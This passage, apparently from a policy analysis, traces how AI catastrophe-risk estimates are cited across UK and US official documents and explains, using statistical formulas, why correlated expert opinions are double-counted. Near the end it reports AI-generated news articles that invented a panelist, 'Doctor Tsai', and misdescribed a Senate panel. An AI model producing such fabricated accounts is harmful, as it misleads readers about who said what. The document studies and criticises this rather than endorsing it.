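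Politicians repeated the warnings more readily than the number attached to them. Sanders wrote on social media that the people building AI admit it "could threaten the future of humanity", a claim that holds whether the probability is 1 percent or 10 percent. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, did use a percentage, saying that "even a 5% chance" of an AI-assisted bioweapon, entrenched authoritarian rule or a rogue AI bringing down the economy would be too great a risk. The figure matches the median in the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, but Lawrence first said that he couldn't see the future, and he was setting a limit on acceptable risk. The disasters he listed also fall short of extinction.

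Lawrence's approach has an advantage over quoting Hinton or Hubinger because it separates how much risk a voter should tolerate from how much risk there is. People who reject every existing estimate can still discuss whether 5 percent would be too much. But they would need some evidence about the actual risk before deciding whether to halt development, and Lawrence wanted to halt it now.

Sanders next arranged for senators to hear from Hinton. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* announced a bipartisan meeting for 16 September, at which Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra would speak for an hour. Common Dreams called the meeting a "hearing", though it was to be private. Senators would be able to ask Hinton which of his figures he stood by, what outcome it covered and over what period, but the public would not hear his answers.

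## How official documents cite one another

At Sanders's panel, speakers quoted Hinton or gave their own figures. Official papers draw more on other official papers, and they usually repeat a reference or a conclusion rather than a probability. One British chain of citations runs from a parliamentary briefing in July 2023 to a government report in June 2026, and no document in it repeats a catastrophe estimate from another. The only survey result repeated is the 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035, which the Lords committee took from the UK government's discussion paper.

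### The Lords Library briefing

The House of Lords Library (2023) prepared a briefing for a debate on 24 July 2023, the day before Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified in Washington. The briefing lists fifteen dangers of AI, with existential risk last, all taken from an article on the Forbes website by the futurist Bernard Marr. It also quotes the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, whose signatories asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". It gives no likelihood for either danger and omits the Statement on AI Risk, published two months earlier.

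The main percentage forecasts in the House of Lords Library briefing concern jobs. The briefing cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that about 7 percent of UK jobs could face a high probability of automation within five years, and just under 30 percent within twenty. It also includes PwC's definition of "high", which was over 70 percent, so readers could distinguish the share of jobs from the probability for each job. People often miss this distinction when they quote the AI Impacts surveys.

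Two later documents cite the briefing, but not for catastrophic risk. In October 2023 the Government Office for Science listed it in Annex A among eight "high-quality reports" on the current risks of AI. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited it and a research paper for a list of social problems that language models might make worse. Both citations are harmless because they send readers to a review for background and don't treat it as an authority on a disputed question. Readers who follow either citation to the briefing can reach the Forbes article in one more step.

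Annex A makes the briefing hard to trace. The Office attributed it to "Parliament", so readers could mistake a librarian's summary for a parliamentary finding. The note numbers in that part of the annex are also off by one, so the note on "Parliament" leads to an International Monetary Fund paper about AI in finance.

### "Honest brokerage"

Angela McLean, who heads the Government Office for Science, gave evidence on 28 November 2023 at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's final public hearing on language models. Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked how well the government understood the risks, including existential ones. According to the committee's transcript, McLean recommended the discussion paper, which she described as a sort of "call to arms". She recommended Annex A even more strongly, calling it "a piece of honest brokerage" that set out what people on each side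 thought.

McLean relayed a recommendation of Annex A without repeating its contents, including its conclusions about existential risk. Fraser asked where the UK should "land" between the two sides, then narrowed the question to warning signs when McLean asked what she meant. McLean therefore never had to say how likely a catastrophe was.

She also told peers that other people had called Annex A one of the most balanced accounts to come out of government. She didn't name them, and some of the annex's authors were sitting behind her. Her praise shows that the Office stood by its work, but it isn't an outside review.

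McLean's answer about warning signs had more effect on the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. She said nobody yet had "an engineer's description between here and the catastrophic risk". The committee quoted from her answer and asked the AI Safety Institute to assess "engineering pathways to catastrophic risk". A footnote gives the question number, so readers can find the original.

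The committee's conclusion slightly narrowed McLean's point. She was talking about the more catastrophic AI risks in general, whereas the committee wrote that there were no warning signs for a "rapid and uncontrollable escalation of capabilities". Her statement would cover a terrorist who used an existing model to make a pathogen, but the committee's might not.

The committee kept another of McLean's remarks in context. She had said that everyone was "extremely worried" about the next year's election, and the committee quoted the phrase in its passage on disinformation. The chapter also covers extinction, where the phrase could easily have been misused.

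McLean and the committee seem to have disagreed about whether the government had already published a risk register for language models. She told peers that it had, and that the document gave "some vague sense" of how likely each problem was. She probably meant Annex B, the third paper published before the Bletchley summit. Nine weeks later, the committee recommended that the government publish an AI risk register, so its members evidently didn't consider Annex B a risk register.

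### How the Lords committee used the government's papers

The committee cited Annex A, which McLean had recommended for its balance, once in its discussion of security and existential risks. Members wrote that they had "found little consistency in terms or methods across the literature", and gave the discussion paper and both annexes as examples in a footnote. The later passages on catastrophic and existential risk don't cite Annex A.

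The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited the government discussion paper in at least seven footnotes of the chapter, under three titles: *Frontier AI*, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* and *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*. Three of these footnotes are in the section's seven paragraphs on existential risk. The first supports a description of how people might lose control, the second supports the 10 percent figure, and the third supports the remark that some experts remain concerned. Anyone who counted titles without following the links would mistake the paper for several sources.

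The government also informed the committee through a submission from the science department, which had published the discussion paper. In a footnote, the committee lists this submission among the sources for its judgement that catastrophes are less likely within three years. Any resemblance between the committee's verdict and the government's is therefore partly due to the government's own input.

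Two documents sometimes use similar wording even when neither cites the other. The table compares the verdicts in Annex A, the Lords report and the Office's latest set of AI scenarios.

| Document | Event | Verdict | Period | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex A, October 2023 | Human extinction or societal collapse | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" | None | None |
| Lords report, February 2024 | Thousands of UK deaths and tens of billions in damage | Not likely, but "cannot be ruled out" | Three years | Two professors' oral evidence and five submissions |
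| Lords report, February 2024 | Threat to human life worldwide | "Remote chance" | None | None |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, June 2026 | "Serious, potentially even existential harms" | AI could cause them "without government intervention" | None | None in the summary |

In the first two verdicts, the Office and the committee answered different questions in nearly the same words. The Office was writing about extinction or the collapse of society at any time, while the committee was writing about an event that might kill a few thousand people by early 2027. Someone who saw the verdicts quoted side by side might wrongly conclude that government scientists and a parliamentary committee had both examined the same danger and decided that nobody could rule it out.

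The UK government named the three surveys behind the committee's 10 percent figure in a note, so readers can trace the figure to its original sources in two steps. Lord Strasburger relied on the "remote chance" verdict in the November 2024 debate, although it has no traceable source.

### The scenario reports of 2025 and 2026

In Annex A, the Office promised to publish a fuller account of its five scenarios for 2030 "shortly". The account came out eighteen months later, in April 2025, but the Office had developed the scenarios in 2023, as *AI Scenarios 2030* acknowledges. An official who cited the 2025 publication alongside Annex A as a more recent opinion would be citing the same work twice.

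The Government Office for Science explains in the 2026 report how it chose the original five scenarios. It started with five major uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. Staff removed the inconsistent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

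The experts voted for variety, so the result doesn't show how likely any scenario is. A danger's appearance in one of five scenarios doesn't mean it has a 20 percent chance of happening. The Office also expects the real future to include elements of every scenario, so the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100 percent.

In Annex A, the Government Office for Science credited more than 30 people from industry and academia, along with several government departments. By 2026, the number of experts cited for the same scenarios was more than 70, which may include officials or people who joined after October 2023. The larger number doesn't make the scenarios better evidence about the risk, because the Office reports no vote on how large the risk is.

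The Office worked with the AI Security Institute and the science department on the June 2026 edition. It kept the method and most of the uncertainties, but added job losses as a sixth and rewrote the evidence for all six. It again chose not to estimate how likely each scenario is.

The Government Office for Science's statement on existential risk changed more. In 2023 the Office wrote that there wasn't enough evidence to rule out the threat, but that many experts considered it highly unlikely. In the summary of the 2026 report, it wrote that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential harms", and didn't mention the experts who doubted this.

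The new condition, "without government intervention", reflects how the scenarios were built. In both editions the Office left out new UK government action so that policymakers could test their own plans against the scenarios. It didn't test whether such action would remove the danger, so a minister couldn't fairly cite the sentence as evidence that regulation would work.

There may have been good reasons for a more worried tone. The Office cites estimates from METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, of the longest programming tasks that the best models can complete about half the time. That length rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. The Office cautions that this result covers one kind of task at partial reliability and doesn't imply the same independence elsewhere. The increase is evidence about ability, and can't show whether the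 experts who thought extinction very unlikely had changed their minds. The AI Impacts survey that recorded higher estimates among researchers came out three months after the Office's report.

The Office was less careful with a claim from Anthropic. It wrote that AI systems had "been found" to substantially increase the risk of severe misuse and cited an Anthropic press release, but didn't say in the sentence itself that an AI company had announced the finding. The Office's earlier warning in Annex A, that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what people in the industry say, would have been useful here.

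The Office wants the scenarios to become a "shared baseline for cross-government thinking" on AI. That would make departments' plans more consistent. But papers from several departments describing the same danger might then all be based on the same report, so a committee shouldn't treat their agreement as confirmation.

### The International AI Safety Report

McLean told peers in November 2023 that she would be the UK's adviser on the review commissioned at the Bletchley summit. That review became the International AI Safety Report.

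In June 2026 her office, the Government Office for Science, cited that year's edition in the introduction to the new scenarios. The citation supported the statement that AI systems can pass professional exams in law and medicine, write working software and outperform experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions. This is an ordinary use of a review. The claims concern test results, which people can check, and the Office then warned that progress was uneven and that serious weaknesses remained.

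By contrast, the summary gives no citation for its sentence about existential harms, the most serious claim in the document. A hurried reader might assume that the international review supports this claim, because the Office cites the review for others nearby.

The same few people also appear at several points in the chain of citations. Bengio's Senate testimony is a source for the discussion paper, which he also reviewed. He chairs the international review as well. McLean's office wrote an annex to the discussion paper and later cited the international review. Each step is reasonable, since governments consult well-known specialists. But a legislator who found similar warnings in the testimony, the discussion paper and the international review would be hearing partly from Bengio each time.

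### Testimony as a source

One American chain of citations begins with an Anthropic study that the public can't read. Amodei based his forecast about biological attacks on it when he testified to the Senate in July 2023. Seven months later, Gladstone AI listed his written testimony among the 14 references in the executive summary of its report for the State Department. A company's account of its own research had become a source for a report that the government had paid for. The evidence looked more official at each stage, but it was no stronger.

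Catastrophe estimates were repeated less often. Neither Beall nor Clark quoted one in his opening statement to the House in June 2025, and the hosts of Schumer's forum included none from it in their roadmap.

Citations of published experiments are easier to trace. Russell, Bengio and the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee all directly cited the preprint about students who used chatbots to identify possible pandemic pathogens, so these three official mentions refer to a single experiment. The committee added that an attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities.

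An estimate of what Russia's 2016 online disinformation campaign cost was given to a Lords committee in London and later repeated in Washington with a different value. Lyric Jain, who runs a company that counters disinformation, gave the committee the estimate. The committee reported that the campaign cost "at least $10 million" and that private individuals could now generate comparable material for $1,000. Russell, who had given evidence at the same session, put the original cost at about $20 million in his statement to Schumer's forum.

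Both versions could be fair accounts of what Jain said, since $20 million is "at least" $10 million. But the cost falls by a factor of 10,000 in one and 20,000 in the other. The committee also compared the cost of a whole campaign with the cost of producing its material, whereas Russell gave $1,000 as the cost of the campaign itself, which would also need people to spread the material. Anyone who found both documents might report that official sources put the original cost between $10 million and $20 million, even though both figures come from one witness's estimate.

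## How much independent support the repeated figures give

Three of the sixteen documents and events in the table below include a numerical catastrophe estimate. The estimates come from six root sources, each appearing in only one row. In these cases, at least, officials did not keep repeating the same few figures.

| Document or event | Catastrophe estimate | Root source |
|---|---|---|
| House of Lords Library briefing, July 2023 | None | – |
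| Senate hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell, July 2023 | None | – |
| LeCun's Senate testimony, September 2023 | None | – |
| UK government discussion paper, October 2023 | None | – |
| Annex A, October 2023 | None in the text | – |
| Eleven statements to Schumer's forum, December 2023 | 1 in 10 million over 100 years, in one statement | Ng's own calculation |
| Lords committee report, February 2024 | No number, only "remote chance" | None cited |
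| Gladstone AI report, February 2024 | 4–20% in 2024 | Gladstone's informal poll |
| Senate roadmap, May 2024 | None | – |
| RAND assessment, 2024 | None for AI | – |
| Lords debate, November 2024 | None in the speeches on existential risk | – |
| House hearing on China and AI, June 2025 | None in the opening statements or early questions | – |
| House roundtable, April 2026 | None in the press account | – |
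| Sanders's panel, April 2026 | 10–20%; "a lot higher than 20%"; above 50%; at least 10% | Hinton; Tegmark; Krueger; unnamed surveys, presumably by AI Impacts |
| *AI Scenarios 2030*, June 2026 | None | – |
| Sanders's letter to AI companies, August 2026 | None | – |

Four of the six root sources come from Sanders's panel, which was almost certainly not a formal hearing. Without it, only Ng's calculation and Gladstone's poll remain, and neither is among the figures people quote most. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and the AI Impacts results on extinction were cited only at the panel. Amodei's and Musk's estimates don't appear in the table.

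The totals depend partly on what counts as one document. Counting the eleven forum statements separately would raise the number of documents to 26, but the number that state a figure would still be three. The totals also omit the answers senators heard when Schumer asked people for their p(doom), because nobody published a list of them.

The sixteen cases are prominent hearings, inquiries and reports, most of which dealt directly with extreme risks from AI, and they weren't chosen at random. Figures could be more common in them than in official discussion of AI generally, or less common if witnesses at obscure hearings quote numbers that no journalist reports. The counts describe only these cases, so 3 out of 16 isn't an estimate of how often officials quote a probability.

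### A wider sample of hearings

A text analysis of many more transcripts would help, but the closest published one doesn't count probabilities. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. She grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it.

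One of Leach's six hearings is already in the table, and the number she examines most closely, Russell's $14 quadrillion, is an estimate of benefits. Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, but her figures put industry's share at either 48 or 63 percent. She counts ten industry representatives and gives the number of people who testified as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

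Her examples show that senators dropped hedges from hopeful claims as well as frightening ones. In May 2023 Altman said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. In July Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses". At the same hearing he shortened Amodei's estimate of two to three years for biological attacks to two. He seems to have simplified both hopeful and alarming claims from experts, which is some evidence that he didn't simply favour the alarming ones.

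A count of figures can also understate how much officials rely on one person. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) includes remarks by American policymakers and experts. One speaker mentions "Hinton or others" who worry about the end of humanity, and says, "I don't think we can afford to ignore that". The remark relies on Hinton's reputation but contains no estimate of catastrophe, so a count would miss it.

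### Twelve estimates that are worth about one

In July 2023 Blumenthal told his three witnesses that the existential threat had been "mentioned by many more than just the three of you". Agreement among many experts is good evidence only if they didn't all make the same mistake, and statisticians have a simple way to allow for that possibility.

Suppose a committee averages n estimates of the same probability. Each has an error, which is its distance from the truth, and all the errors have the same variance, σ². The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average's error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent estimates it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that would be just as informative:

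m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985). The table shows the result for twelve estimates and for a group so large that adding more people would not change it.

| Correlation (ρ) | Twelve estimates are worth | Any number of estimates is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 5 |
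| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.8, twelve experts count as about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would count as hardly more. The 0.8 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for catastrophe estimates. To measure it, researchers would need many forecasts by the same people about events whose outcomes are now known, and whether AI will cause a catastrophe is not yet known.

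Correlations as high as 0.8 occur in other fields. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five pieces of information, the average correlation was 0.60. Some of these values may be high because the experts were all correct, and agreement of that kind isn't a problem. These results show that 0.8 isn't an extreme assumption, but not that it is correct for AI. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives a milder example in which ten similar experts provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which implies a correlation between about 0.26 and 0.44.

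Dependence also makes experts look more certain than they should be. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the spread of their estimates will typically be only about 45 percent as large as their errors. Several well-known people giving figures near 20 percent could therefore all be far too high or all be far too low.

The formula assumes that all the sources are estimating the same thing, but the six root sources in the first table are not. Gladstone's poll covered one year, Ng's calculation covered a century, and Tegmark was talking about the end of civilisation as we know it. Their answers range from 1 in 10 million to more than 50 percent. An average of them would not be meaningful, and most of them don't support Hinton's 10 to 20 percent even if they are fully independent of it.

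### Counting one source five times

Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability, shows how badly repetition can mislead. It is easiest to apply to odds. A legislator who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of catastrophe has odds of 1 to 99. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to give a warning when a catastrophe is coming as when one isn't. After reading the expert's warning, she should triple her odds to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3 percent.

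She then meets the same warning in a hearing, a committee report, a briefing and a newspaper. If she treats each as a new source and triples her odds every time, her estimate rises to 8, 21, 45 and finally 71 percent (odds of 243 to 99), even though she has received no new information since the first reading.

If the five warnings came from different people whose errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent warnings, and the probability should be just under 4 percent. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) states that many independent experts together provide nearly perfect information, while any number of exact copies of one expert are no more accurate than that expert alone.

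These numbers are also illustrations, and there is no evidence that any legislator updated her beliefs this way. But readers of official papers could easily count the same evidence more than once. Russell, Bengio and the Lords committee all cited the same chatbot experiment. If that experiment deserved to triple the odds, a reader who started at 1 percent should move to about 3 percent, but would reach about 21 percent by counting it three times. Russell did warn readers of his forum statement that it drew partly on his July testimony.

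Automatic summaries make the problem worse. Citizen Portal published at least two AI-generated articles that seem to describe Sanders's panel. One reports that researchers' public estimates "may understate the danger" and says a "Doctor Tsai" agreed, though none of the four panelists has that name. Someone searching for testimony could easily mistake the two articles for records of separate hearings with different witnesses.

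### Why separate sources can share errors

Hinton, Krueger and the AI Impacts respondents are different root sources, but their errors may be correlated. Broomell and Budescu model an expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus random error. Two experts who see the same evidence and weigh it identically differ only in their random errors. If the variance of the random error is a quarter of the variance of the weighted average, the correlation between their opinions is 0.8.

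Experts who rely on different evidence aren't necessarily independent, because the evidence can be related. One expert might expect powerful AI soon because companies are using more computing power, and another because models are getting better at exams. But the extra computing power is part of the reason for the better exam results, so both forecasts could be wrong if computing power stopped growing.

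Much of the case for extinction risk also consists of shared arguments. Bengio and Russell told senators that machines will pursue badly specified goals, while Bourgon and Tegmark compared humanity's prospects with those of animals that humans have displaced. Such arguments may be sound, but agreement among the people who accept them doesn't test them, because people who were persuaded for the same mistaken reason would agree just as much.

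Experts also hear one another's opinions, which can make their own less independent. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of the July hearing, the witnesses usually answered in turn. When Blumenthal asked about threats to elections, Bengio began with "I agree with all of that", and Russell said he would like to support the other two witnesses. Bengio later argued against publishing dangerous models partly by quoting Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open-source nuclear bombs. These remarks concerned policy and near-term dangers, not the probability of extinction, but they show how quickly experts' opinions can converge. Schumer's participants also stated their p(doom)s in a shared meeting, whereas AI Impacts' respondents filled in a questionnaire separately.

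Survey respondents who answer separately may still be influenced by what they have already read. Hinton and Bengio are famous in the field, and a researcher who has never thought carefully about extinction might repeat a number from an interview. The results give some reason to doubt that this effect is large. AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey before the Statement on AI Risk and its next survey after it, and the medians for the general and loss-of-control versions of the extinction question were the same in both. But the medians could have stayed the same even if respondents were influenced, since people answer in round numbers and the sample changed.

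A better test would be to ask researchers for their estimates before and after they heard a well-known person's view. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used a before-and-after design, but it surveyed the self-selected audience at a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. It therefore can't show how much Hinton or Bengio influenced the AI Impacts results.

Well-known experts can also be influenced by their colleagues' estimates. Krueger says Hinton lowered his public figure out of regard for other experts. If so, that figure is partly a summary of their opinions. The effect could be large. An expert might privately believe the risk is 50 percent, think that colleagues put it at 5 percent, and publish 15 percent. If the published figure is a weighted average of the other two, the colleagues' estimate has more than three-quarters of the weight. A committee that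 treated a survey of those colleagues as separate confirmation would largely be counting their opinion twice.

### In defence of officials

It is normal for many reports to cite the same survey, and they should if it is better than the alternatives. But ten reports citing one survey do not amount to ten surveys. The UK government's discussion paper is the best example of clear sourcing, because officials named the three surveys behind their statement about human-level AI. The Lords committee's version was harder to recognise as the same evidence.

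This defence is sound for catastrophe estimates, but it is rarely needed. The AI Impacts results on extinction appear in only one of the sixteen cases, in which Krueger referred to surveys without naming them. Quoting those results in Annex A, with the sample size and response rate, would have given ministers more information than an unsourced remark about "many experts".

Averaging many judgements cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove a bias that people share. This limits another defence, that quoting a survey is quite unlike quoting one celebrity because a survey already combines many judgements. According to *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014), it is uncontroversial that a group's combined judgement beats the average member's when members are largely unbiased and independent. People who bet on sports can break that condition by sharing a bias.

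The number of respondents is a poor guide to how much cancels out. Grace and colleagues received 2,637 answers to the extinction questions in 2023. Even if the correlation between respondents' errors were only 0.05, those answers would be worth about 20 independent ones. At 0.8 they would be worth 1.25, only slightly better than asking a single researcher chosen at random. (The formula applies to averages, and the usual headline figure is a median, so these are rough comparisons.)

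Pooling also works only if people know something about the question. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives the example of asking everyone in France for India's gross domestic product, which would probably produce a wildly wrong average. AI researchers know far more about AI than the French public knows about India's economy, but, as Grace and colleagues concede, it is much less clear whether that knowledge helps them predict extinction. The defence therefore supports preferring the survey to any one person's estimate, as Krueger did when he cited surveys beside his own number, but it does not support treating 5 or 10 percent as a measurement.

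Gladstone's poll gets less help from this defence, because it combined the answers of only five to ten people.

A committee can gain more independent evidence by choosing different kinds of witnesses than by adding more of the same kind. Broomell and Budescu report a 1978 result by the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who showed that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation within the group helps more than adding one who is simply the most accurate person available. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a thirteenth similar estimate would raise the total from 1.224 to 1.226. An equally accurate but independent estimate, given its proper weight, would raise it to about 2.2. By this standard, Schumer's forum was better designed than Sanders's panel because it included Ng and Omaar, who reasoned in different ways and reached different conclusions.

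The remaining defence is that officials often need no figure, because they argue from how bad a catastrophe would be or how it could happen. This is true of most entries in the table. The July hearing relied on arguments about goals and on tests of existing models, the Lords debate on precaution, and Sanders's August letter on incidents that companies had reported. Hearings outside the table also took this approach. According to a printed record from the 2023–24 Congress, the Senate Homeland Security Committee heard that lawmakers had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists to develop and use unconventional weapons.

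Legislators can check the steps of an argument themselves, which they can't do with a personal estimate. If Bengio's comparison between goals and contracts is valid, it doesn't need support from a second witness, and hearing it from Russell too does no harm. But officials risk double-counting when they treat the number of people making an argument as evidence that it is true, as Blumenthal did when he mentioned the many other experts who shared his witnesses' concern. An account of how a catastrophe could happen also doesn't show how likely it is.
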